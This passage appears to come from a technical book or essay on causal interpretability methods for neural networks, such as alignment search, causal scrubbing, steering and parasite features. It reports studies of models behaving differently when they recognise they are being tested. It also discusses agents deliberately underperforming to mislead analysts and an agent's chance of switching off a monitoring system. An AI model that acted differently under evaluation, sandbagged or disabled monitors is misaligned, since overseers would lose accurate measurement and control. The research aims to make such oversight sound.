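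2. A computer starts with some rotation of the layer's activations. It performs many swaps in the rotated coordinates, rotates the results back and records the network's outputs.
3. It measures how far these outputs are from the ones the algorithm predicts, then adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the difference.
4. It repeats the swaps and adjustments until the rotation stops improving.

Gradient descent, the same procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts the rotation while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

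### Two pairs of objects

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a hierarchical equality task. The network takes two pairs of objects as input and should output "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a three-layer network that got every answer right, including for objects that were not in its training data.

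The natural algorithm works out whether the left pair matches, does the same for the right pair, and compares the two results. Two other algorithms also solve the task. One stores only whether the left pair matches and leaves everything else to the final step, and the other stores only the identity of the first object. All three always give the right answer, so the network's ordinary outputs can't tell us which of them it follows. The best scores in the first layer were:

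| Variables in the algorithm | Learned rotation | Search through groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Chance is about 0.5, so the network has variables for whether the pairs match, and a search restricted to neurons would largely have missed them. The first two algorithms are compatible, since the second is the first with one variable left out. In the third layer, scores for the natural algorithm fell to about 0.5, probably because the network had already combined the two results. The figures for the learned rotation are the best of three runs, measured on the swaps used to train it, so they may be somewhat too high.

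The network might have stored the objects themselves rather than whether they matched. To check, the researchers searched for the first object's identity in the dimensions that held the left pair's result. The score was again about 0.5, and they concluded that the network had stored the relation without the objects.

The same check had the opposite result for BERT. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, as in "someone in a taxi" and "someone in a car". A learned rotation scored 1.00 for an algorithm with two variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. But the second variable could be split, with a score of 0.98, into two parts that each hold the identity of one word. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the network could pass the test without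 storing the relation. Similarly, a set of activations could pass a test for "honesty" because it holds what the model believes and what it is about to say, even if nothing in it represents whether the two agree.

A high score shows that when researchers copy these activations between these inputs, the network's outputs match the algorithm's in that share of cases. The researchers proposed the variables, so the score can't reveal one they didn't think of. The score also depends on how much freedom the search has. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks that did the task no better than chance. It didn't raise the score in small networks, but it did in networks with hidden layers far larger than the input. With no limits on the alignment map, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm.

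### Scrubbing and steering

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a different test, which makes only the replacements that should not matter if the network implements the algorithm. In the adding network, we could replace the activations at L on (1, 2, 3) with those on (0, 3, 8), and the output should still be 6 because the partial sum is 3 on both. Parts of the network that have no role in the algorithm get activations from random inputs. The test makes as many of these replacements as it can at once, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

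Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two explanations that each combined two of three claims about the network's parts preserved 84 and 88 per cent of its performance, and one that combined all three preserved 72 per cent. In a second network, the researchers studied "induction", in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. The standard explanation preserved only 35 per cent of performance, and a version that allowed information to travel by more routes preserved 86 per cent.

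Geiger and colleagues fit causal scrubbing into their general scheme by giving it a high-level model whose only variables are the input, the output, and whether the network has been scrubbed. Causal scrubbing uses the proposed algorithm only to choose which inputs to borrow activations from, and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. It therefore doesn't test whether changing a variable changes the output as predicted. It also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. For example, if every test prompt in a dataset were also written in a formal style, an explanation based on testing would do as well as one based on style.

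Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, has since said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon such work a few months later. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy network, and recommends judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks had sometimes passed, including one for modular arithmetic.

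Activation steering, which is more popular for large models, adds a fixed vector to the activations, such as the average difference between the activations on honest and dishonest answers. Steering fits the same scheme if the permitted interventions are additions of the vector instead of swaps, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose a neuron is 0 on every real input, but setting it to 1 would make the model refuse any request. Steering that neuron controls refusal, but the neuron plays no part in the model's ordinary refusals, and swapping its value between inputs would change nothing. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an analysis without interchange interventions may show how to control a network's reasoning but will not uncover how the network reasons.

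### Truthfulness

Researchers agree on algorithms for arithmetic and word relations, so these are convenient to test. For truthfulness, they often choose a more limited target. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses distributed alignment search and interchange intervention accuracy to predict whether a language model's output is correct. Friedl and colleagues use "truthfulness" to mean this kind of correctness, and an answer can be truthful in that sense without being honest.

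*Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to test a method that edits activations directly. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 classify each answer by whether it is true and whether it is informative. Informativeness matters because a model could avoid false answers by giving uninformative ones. A better score would show that the edits improve answers, but not that the edited activations are a variable for truthfulness, because edits that made the model more careful or less likely to repeat popular beliefs could also raise the score.

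### Awareness of being tested

Several studies from 2026 intervene on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it and not using it in earnest. If this recognition makes a model refuse more harmful requests, safety tests will overstate how often it refuses in real use. As a causal graph, the hypothesis is:

signs of a test → evaluation awareness → refusal

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) looked for the middle variable with probes and steering. Probes distinguished evaluation from deployment with an AUROC of up to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at three layers along the direction that separates the two contexts changed its results on three tasks, while random vectors of the same size had no such effect. For example, the success rate of harmful requests shifted by 7.5 percentage points.

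The random vectors rule out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, but they don't show that the direction is awareness rather than something that accompanies it. The same study found that models' ability to recognise a test depended heavily on format. When the researchers moved the material into another format, that ability largely disappeared, with a best AUROC of 0.62, while a probe trained on the original format still scored at least 0.98. "Evaluation awareness" could refer to either the model's own judgement, which the change of format disrupted, or the internal signal, which persisted.

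A steering vector's name is also weak evidence about what it changes. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each activation using a few features from a large set. Steering with features related to scheming increased the model's evaluation awareness, but steering with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please people, increased it by a similar amount. A researcher who had tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming is specifically linked to noticing tests.

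*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) examines the causal arrow from evaluation awareness to refusal. Earlier studies had steered models towards awareness and seen more refusals. Feng and colleagues object that the steering vector might also increase refusals directly, in which case the result would not show whether awareness affects refusal.

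The researchers studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, mainly QwQ-32B. Another language model marked the sentences in which a model said it was being tested. The researchers ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between those sentences and the rest of the same reasoning. To intervene, they fixed the top-ranked neurons at the average values they had outside the marked sentences. As a control, they did this to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers.

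Without intervention, the models produced statements about being tested in 12.6 to 51.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Holding 5,000 of the selected neurons at fixed values cut this to at most 1.4 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect. Fixing neurons chosen on one benchmark also reduced these statements on others, and accuracy on tests of general ability did not change. This is good evidence that the neurons help to produce statements about being tested.

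In QwQ-32B, the intervention also reduced refusals, as the causal graph predicts. Feng and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The written remark about a test no longer influences the answer.
- The model is less aware of the test, whether or not it says so.
- The neurons push towards refusal directly, apart from any awareness.

On questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 selected neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent. Fixing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5 per cent. The loss of remarks about a test therefore can't fully explain the drop in refusals.

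For the third, they found a direction in the activations that separates refusing from complying. They repeated the intervention but kept each layer's output along that direction unchanged. The model still rarely mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals returned. Feng and colleagues estimate that the neurons' direct effect accounts for 48 to 57 per cent of the fall in refusals and the missing remarks about tests for 4 to 10 per cent, though the latter share could be zero. Unspoken awareness could explain at most the remaining 39 to 47 per cent, because other internal changes may have contributed.

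So a researcher who treated these neurons as the "evaluation awareness" node would greatly overestimate the effect of awareness on refusal. Setting their values changes both awareness and something else that affects refusal, just as a diet can affect the heart both through cholesterol and in other ways.

The evidence that the intervention reduces unspoken awareness is weaker than the evidence about remarks. Feng and colleagues measured this awareness with a probe whose AUROC was 0.81. Before the model began to reason, fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98. Fixing random neurons, which have no known connection with tests, lowered it by 1.07, more than half as much.

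Fixing neurons at their average activation tests less than swapping in their activations from another prompt. It can show that a model needs the neurons to mention tests, but not that they hold a value which later parts of the network use in the same way on every prompt. To test for that, a researcher could write each harmful request in two versions, one that looks like a benchmark question and one that looks like a message from a real user. If the neurons hold such a value, copying their activations from the benchmark version to the user version should make the model refuse as often as it does on the benchmark version, without changing what it takes the request to be about. Some swaps should also be between different requests. If the activations came from a harmless benchmark question and were copied into a harmful user message, awareness of being tested should raise refusals, whereas a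 decision to comply would lower them.

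## What a successful test leaves unproved

Suppose a researcher makes these swaps, and the model refuses exactly when the hypothesis about evaluation awareness predicts. This is strong evidence if the researcher chose the neurons beforehand, but weaker if a computer searched for an alignment map that made the swaps succeed, because a flexible enough search can succeed on almost any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves a theorem to this effect and shows that such searches can succeed even on networks that can't do the task.

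### A map that does the work itself

The theorem concerns a network and an algorithm for the same task. If five assumptions hold, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention on the network agree with the algorithm:

- We could list the possible inputs one after another, as we can with texts or digital images.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
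- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
- The network has room to give every variable in the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The first four are plausible for a large language model. The paper proves that the second almost certainly holds for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random and we ignore rounding. The third can fail because some models can't make every word in their vocabulary the most likely one, but this seems rare in practice.

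The network that adds three numbers illustrates the proof. One algorithm for this task first computes the partial sum S = x + y. We give every possible input a serial number; for example, (1, 2, 3) might be number 17 and (4, 5, 6) number 42. We then build a map that re-describes a layer's activations so that we can read the current input's serial number from any single coordinate, and we assign one coordinate to S. If we read 42 there, we can look up the input and calculate that S is 4 + 5 = 9.

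We now copy that coordinate from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). It now encodes 42, while the other coordinates still encode 17. No ordinary input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it represents. We get S = 9 from 42 and z = 3 from 17, so the algorithm's answer is 12. We choose activations that make the network output 12, which the third assumption guarantees exist. Slightly different activations give the same output, so there are enough for every combination to have its own. Once we have done this for every combination, every swap succeeds.

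The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and turn activations into outputs, because the map does the addition. The same construction works for an algorithm that adds y and z first, or for one with a pointless variable, as long as the algorithm gets the totals right.

This matters for eliciting latent knowledge. An algorithm can work out the truth and report it or, like an evaluation simulator, work out what the evaluator believes and report that. If the evaluator makes no mistakes on a set of questions, and a network answers them all correctly and meets the other assumptions, then the network matches both algorithms perfectly, each under a different alignment map.

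The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. A researcher has to find one by training on a limited number of swaps, and the proof does not imply that training will find one or that the trained map will work on new inputs.

### Matching networks that can't do the task

To see what training finds in practice, the researchers returned to the task of comparing two pairs of objects. They tested linear maps against non-linear ones, which were neural networks built so that each layer can run backwards.

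Linear maps reproduced the earlier pattern, in which scores fell sharply by the third layer. With a ten-layer non-linear map, scores were close to perfect in all three layers. The conclusion that the network has combined the two results by the third layer therefore depends on allowing only linear maps. The most complex maps also scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

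The models had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also matched it, less accurately, to the trained versions of the two smallest models, perhaps because training had made those models' activations too similar to one another for the map to extract the necessary information.

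A model that can't do the task can pass the test because the map has learned to do the task. Swapping a prompt with itself would expose this, because that swap changes nothing under any map and the model gives its ordinary wrong answer. Randomly chosen pairs will hardly ever include such a swap, so researchers need to report the model's ordinary accuracy beside its score on the swaps.

The researchers tested linear and non-linear maps on the largest model at different stages of its training, during which it began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. This makes the linear score look more like a measurement of the network, but it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the linear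 map may have learned part of the task too.

The non-linear map also failed in some cases. On the task with two pairs, it scored only about 50 per cent, or chance, for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. The activations did seem to contain that information, since 1.28 million random inputs all produced different activations. On the swaps used to train it, the map scored over 99 per cent when there were only 1,000 of them, but no more than 55 per cent when there were 1.28 million. It probably lacked the capacity to learn such a complicated function. The researchers also repeated the language experiment on five separately trained copies of the largest Pythia model, and found no good map for one copy that could do the task.

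The theorem doesn't guarantee the result of every test in practice, but it does mean that a search may fail because the map is too limited or succeed because the map is powerful.

### Many explanations of one network

More than one explanation can fit a network even without a complicated map. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Maxime Méloux and co-authors showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of that network.

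Suppose a network copies ten input numbers into ten hidden neurons, and its output neuron adds them all at once. A researcher proposes that it adds the first two numbers and then the rest. Replacing the values of the first two hidden neurons with their values from another input always gives the total that this algorithm predicts, so the proposal passes the test. An algorithm that starts by adding any other group of two to nine numbers also passes. Counting the first pair, there are 1,012 such groups, so 1,012 different algorithms with a single partial sum fit this network perfectly.

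This kind of disagreement is mostly harmless. Each partial sum has a definite effect on the total, and all 1,012 algorithms correctly predict what happens when someone changes the neurons they refer to. They are wrong only if we read them as separate steps that the network carries out. The two explanations of a truthful-looking model are a more serious case, because they differ only on the questions that the evaluator can't judge.

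A variable's location can also be ambiguous. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the alignment between two given models is not unique. For example, if a partial sum passes unchanged through three layers, a researcher can match it to any of them. A developer can read the variable from whichever layer is convenient, but to remove it, they need to know whether there are other copies.

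### Linking two unrelated directions

The theorem's construction needs an elaborate map, but an example with two neurons shows that even a rotation isn't safe.

A competent language model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", and it would use "are" only for a plural subject. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to such a model to record the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

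We can put numbers on this. Let g be the new neuron, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let n be a neuron that controls the verb, which is singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. Both sentences have singular subjects, so n is −0.5 in each. Now rotate the pair (g, n) by 45 degrees. Leaving out a scale factor, the new coordinates are n + g and n − g:

| | g | n | n + g | n − g | Verb |
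|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| Woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| Man, with n + g from the woman's sentence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |
| Woman, with n + g from the man's sentence | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | is |

Both swaps give the result we would expect if feminine subjects took plural verbs and masculine subjects took singular ones. But the gender neuron isn't connected to anything. The rotation has tied it to n, the neuron that controls the verb, so a difference in gender now changes n.

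Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors had earlier described a similar case, which they called an interpretability illusion. Sutter and colleagues explain that it combines two directions in the activations. The first separates the inputs but doesn't affect the later layers, while the second can change the output but doesn't separate the inputs. A swap along a direction between them carries a difference from the first into the second. Makelov and co-authors argued that such a swap is unfaithful to the network because it relies on a direction that doesn't affect the later layers.

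Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors replied that a variable the network uses can also lie partly along a direction that later layers ignore. (Atticus Geiger, who helped develop the swap test, is a co-author of both papers.) Suppose the earlier layers write grammatical number into both neurons, so that g and n are both −0.5 for a singular subject and 0.5 for a plural one. The later layers read only n. The direction that separates singular from plural is then the diagonal, whose g component has no effect. A swap along the diagonal still transfers information that the network uses to choose the verb.

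This reply seems right, within limits. Relying on an ignored direction isn't enough to make a swap misleading. In these examples, it also depends on whether n already differs between the two inputs. Copying n alone from a plural sentence to a singular one changes the verb, while copying n alone from the woman's sentence to the man's leaves it unchanged. This is easy to check with two neurons because we know which one the later layers read. In a large network, different later components may read different directions, so it is harder to say which part of a swap caused the effect.

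Sutter and colleagues argue that a match can mislead even when the network uses both directions involved. They use the term "parasite feature" for any case where a map links a direction that separates inputs by some property to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. The network might use the information in the first direction for another purpose. They prove that invertible linear maps can create such links whenever both directions exist and the inputs cluster tightly enough along the first. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

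Parasite features have been found in trained models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated all the activations and then applied a further linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the subject's gender control the number of the verb, even in sentences not used to train the map. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

Nobody would seriously propose that grammar works this way, so the result is mainly a warning about the method. Their second example is more troubling because the hypothesis is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. The hypothesis, which comes from an interpretability benchmark, is that a language model might have a variable for the carried 1. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99 per cent of such questions correctly, but the researchers couldn't find the variable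 in it using rotations. They apparently could with the slightly more flexible maps. When they copied "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, a successful swap changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts.

They then investigated how the map had done this by moving the model's activations to many points in the two coordinates and recording how the answers changed. The activations for additions with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but it was movement along the other diagonal that raised or lowered the answer by 10. For comparison, they repeated this with subject-verb agreement, which the model does follow. In that case, singular and plural sentences lay within the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

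Erasing both coordinates lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model can add without them. Erasing random pairs gave an average accuracy of 99.12 per cent, with a variation of 0.13, so the two coordinates may still matter slightly. Other parts of a network can also compensate for a removed part. The researchers call the result strong evidence, not proof, and add that Llama could still represent the carry non-linearly.

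A causal graph of evaluation awareness could be wrong in the same way. A model's activations will probably differ between prompts that look like a benchmark and prompts that look like a user's message, and some direction in them will raise refusals. A search could link that difference to that direction, and the resulting graph could pass every swap, even if the model refuses benchmark prompts for an unrelated reason, such as their blunter wording. Training the model to ignore signs of a test would then leave its refusals unchanged.

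### Activations that no input produces

In the two-neuron example, both swaps set g to 0, a value that no sentence produces. The theorem's proof also depends on combinations that never occur in an ordinary run. One might therefore want to reject any intervention that pushes activations outside their normal range.

Satchel Grant and co-authors study such "divergent representations". According to Sutter and colleagues, Grant's group distinguishes harmless cases, where the unusual part of the activations does not affect the output, from "pernicious" ones, where the intervention activates a pathway that is inactive in ordinary use. In pernicious cases, the output depends on how the network responds to a state it would never have entered by itself.

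Banning all new combinations would be too strict, because a swap is meant to change one variable while leaving the others alone, and this often produces a combination that no input would. Suppose a network computes both whether a number is even and what its last digit is. Copying only the evenness variable from another input can leave the network with an "odd" number that ends in 4. Separating the two variables is how we learn which one the output depends on.

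Measuring how far the activations have moved from their normal range isn't conclusive either. A steering direction may be active on some ordinary inputs, so a swap that uses it can produce a state close to one that is common on those inputs but never occurs on the prompts being tested. In the two-neuron example, n is 0.5 after the first swap, which could be its usual value for a plural subject.

### What the remedies cost

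The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. A linear map has far less room to memorise answers than a neural network does, so it usually can't carry out the theorem's construction. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which is an open question. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that people have criticised linear maps as both too permissive and too strict. When they wrote, they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although some variables need several linear dimensions at once. However, small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do use clearly non-linear representations.

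A linear search will miss a non-linear variable, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't have it. Llama's carry shows how this leads to the opposite error, believing that the network has a variable it lacks. When rotations fail on a plausible hypothesis, the researcher naturally tries a richer map, which may find a parasite. Even a strictly linear search can find one, given the theorem about rotations.

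Another approach is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. The Pythia results suggest this could be informative. As training went on, the non-linear maps needed fewer layers to match the algorithm, and maps with only one or two layers eventually scored perfectly. A curve of scores against complexity would show this change, which the eight-layer map alone would hide. However, researchers have not agreed on how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Those who train probes have debated the same question for years. Their proposals include controlling for a probe's ability to memorise and measuring how compactly it describes the data, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that they never settled the question. A penalty also won't exclude parasites, whose maps can be simpler than the correct map for a non-linear variable.

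Testing on unseen inputs can expose a map that memorises, but its value depends on what is new about them. In the main Pythia experiment, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test swaps, but the same names did, and the untrained models still scored perfectly. When the researchers also used different names, the map for the untrained model failed. For the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map scored reasonably well. The test therefore separated a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't only when the names were new as well as the sentences.

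This is probably the strongest single result for any of the remedies, but it required the researchers to guess what the map might be memorising. That guess is easy for names, but a test of "honesty" might need new topics, new languages, new kinds of lie or situations in which the model has more to gain. Parasites can also pass a test on unseen inputs, because the gender of a new subject still moves the activations in the same direction, and that direction is still linked to the verb.

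Comparing the trained network with an untrained one shows whether the search could have succeeded without training. If the untrained network scores as well as the trained one, the score isn't evidence of what the network learned. For the smallest Pythia models, the untrained versions scored higher. But even if the trained network scores much higher, that doesn't prove that the proposed variable is real. A spurious variable needs a direction that steers the output consistently, and training a model on English may create one. The trained network would then score higher even though the variable was spurious.

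The parasite experiments suggest a different comparison, in which the researcher keeps the network and the type of map but tests an absurd hypothesis. If the same search can make the subject's gender control the verb, its success with a plausible variable is weak evidence for that variable. Interpretability researchers have used a similar control, training probes on arbitrary labels. Such controls seem especially useful in safety research, where nobody knows the right algorithm but wrong ones are easy to invent. Researchers looking for evaluation awareness, for example, could also look for a variable that makes refusals depend on whether the prompt mentions food. The control has to be about as hard to fit as the real hypothesis, though, which takes some care to judge.

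### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take a broader view. They argue that interpretability researchers often make stronger claims than their evidence permits, and they sort those claims by Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their main example is refusal:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
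|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Someone can read refusal off this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Setting those activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the mechanism of refusal, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
| On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, a certain change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

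The features that a sparse autoencoder finds may reconstruct the activations well, but other sets of features might do so too. A written description that predicts when a feature is active establishes an association, but doesn't show what the feature does. Removing a group of components may change a model's behaviour on certain prompts, but removing other groups might have the same effect.

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but a neural network is unusually easy to rerun. If a model has just complied with a harmful request, we can give it the same prompt again, alter an activation and see whether it refuses. High-level counterfactuals are harder to test. To find out whether the model would have refused had it recognised that the request was harmful, we need to know which change to the activations counts as recognising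 it. An alignment map is supposed to specify this change, but several maps may fit the same swaps and imply different changes.

They describe this using identifiability, the property that data and stated assumptions leave only one answer, apart from differences that don't matter. Researchers should state which quantity they are trying to find, which interventions they allow and which explanations they can't tell apart. By this standard, a high score on a set of swaps identifies a group of explanations rather than one. The group might contain the proposed algorithm, other algorithms that agree with it on those swaps, and parasites.

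Researchers who judge a method by its practical results may not mind this. A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse more often can steer it and count the refusals, and for that purpose a parasite that raises refusals works as well as a real variable. Joshi and colleagues reply that causal analysis is still needed to predict when such a success will carry over to new conditions.

Researchers can narrow down the possible explanations only when they can interact with the model in new ways. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at and weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, to separate a variable for sentiment from one for topic, a researcher needs pairs of texts in which only one of the two changes, or an assumption strong enough to replace those pairs.

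## Deriving the variables instead of assuming them

All of these tests require a researcher to propose a high-level variable before looking for it in the network. If the researcher never thinks of the right variable, even a good test won't find it. Other researchers try to derive the variables, or a whole causal model, without proposing them first. They still have to assume something, and for alignment it matters whether their assumptions are any easier to justify than a list of variables.

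### What a robust agent must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent cannot cope with many changes in its environment without learning what causes what. The proof uses a causal influence diagram with one decision, one utility and a set of environment variables, which must include every common cause of its members. The environment changes through "local" interventions, which apply a fixed rule to one variable, such as setting it to a constant or reversing a yes-or-no value, or through random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

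If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, then in almost all environments its choices are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility.

A small example shows how choices can reveal so much. An agent bets on whether a variable Y is 1 or 0, and scores 1 if it is right. We want to know p, the probability that Y is 1 when somebody sets another variable X to 1. We tell the agent that with probability q somebody will set X to 1, and that otherwise somebody will set Y itself to 1. The chance that Y is 1 is then

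q × p + (1 − q)

If p is 0.2, the agent bets on 1 when q is small and on 0 when q is close to 1. It switches at q = 0.625, where the chance of a 1 is one half, so we can solve for p by observing where the agent switches. If we repeat this with X set to 0 and get a different probability, X influences Y, and we have found a causal arrow from the agent's bets without measuring X or Y.

An imperfect agent gives us a less exact estimate of p. If the agent can lose up to 0.1 compared with the best bet, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so our estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27. Richens and Everitt prove that for small losses the error grows in proportion to the loss, and that weak arrows may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that someone with an accurate causal model can work out a good choice after any of these changes. The exceptions covered by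 "almost all" are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes how much a payoff varies but not its average, and so never affects which choice is best.

Richens and Everitt use this result to defend causal definitions of intent, deception and incentives. Critics have doubted that these definitions are practical, because they require causal models that are hard to learn. The theorem suggests that a sufficiently robust agent has already learned such a model, and that we could extract it.

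However, we chose X and Y ourselves when we posed the questions in the example. The theorem takes the environment variables as given, and Richens and Everitt don't consider changes to the set of variables. An agent could divide the world up quite differently and still place the right bets, provided it could translate our descriptions into its own terms. The theorem therefore recovers a causal model in our variables but doesn't show that the agent thinks in them. The model also describes the agent's environment, so we could learn from a doctor's decisions how a treatment affects a disease, but not whether the doctor means to be honest with patients.

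The theorem covers only agents whose decisions don't affect the variables their utility depends on, such as a classifier that labels images. Richens and Everitt expected it to extend further. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later work that, according to its title, establishes the result "even under mediation", meaning for agents that act through their environment.

### Agents with long goals

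*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent can see the current state. Here, a world model is an estimate of those probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.

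The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For n above 1, we can then use the agent's policy alone to calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 when the agent can handle goals with 51 subgoals, and at most 0.01 when it can handle 5,001. If the agent achieves goals only half as often as the best possible agent, the error is still at most 0.1 when it can handle 101 subgoals.

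The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and checking which half it pursues. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door with probability 0.7. We ask the robot to try the door 100 times and let it choose between two goals, each with a different first action: the door opens more than k times, or it opens k times or fewer. A perfect robot chooses "more than k" up to k = 69 and "k or fewer" from k = 70, so we can infer from the switch that the probability is about 0.7 without the robot having to state it. For each transition, the proof needs only about as many either-or goals as there are subgoals in the longest one.

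Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a short-sighted agent, one that is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the next step, need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. They also tested the procedure on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

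This procedure has an advantage over looking inside the network, because it uses only behaviour and trains no map. Its results therefore can't be produced by the map itself, as they can in a flexible search for an alignment map. Richens and colleagues suggest using extracted models to check an agent's plans in domains that people don't understand. The models would be most accurate for the most capable agents, which people most need to check.

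The procedure works only if the agent is competent and acts on that competence. An agent that deliberately does badly on some of our either-or goals would lead us to infer the wrong probabilities. Richens and colleagues also note that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. If we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, which is closer to what we need to define intention. But we still have to list the states before we can use the procedure.

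This could matter for safety. If the states record whether a monitoring system is running, we could find out how likely the agent's actions are to switch it off, but not whether the agent wants to do so. The agent may also know less about causes than the robust agent in the earlier theorem. If two parts of a state change in the same time step, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other.

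Neither paper applies its procedure to a large neural network. The 2025 theorem also requires an agent that observes the whole state and follows a deterministic policy, but a language model that uses tools observes only a small part of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses these requirements, but knowing how an agent's world works is different from knowing the agent's motives.

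### Hidden causes and the changes that reveal them

Causal representation learning aims to recover unmeasured variables from observations, such as pixels or a network's activations. It assumes that these variables produce the observations through an unknown function. Joshi and colleagues note that recovering the variables from the observations alone is impossible without further assumptions. For example, suppose activations are an unknown linear function of two independent, normally distributed variables, each with a variance of 1. Rotating that pair by any angle gives two other variables with the same properties, which explain the activations equally well.

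Interventions can remove the ambiguity. Suppose an intervention quadruples the variance of the first hidden variable and leaves the second alone. Of all the linear combinations of activations, the one whose variance grows by the largest factor is the first hidden variable. We can find it this way without knowing what it is, as long as we know that only one variable changed.

Chandler Squires and co-authors proved a general result of this kind in 2023. They assume that the hidden variables influence each other linearly and that the observations are linear functions of them. One intervention on each hidden variable is then enough to recover the variables and the causal graph between them, up to their order and scale. If one variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the data equally well.

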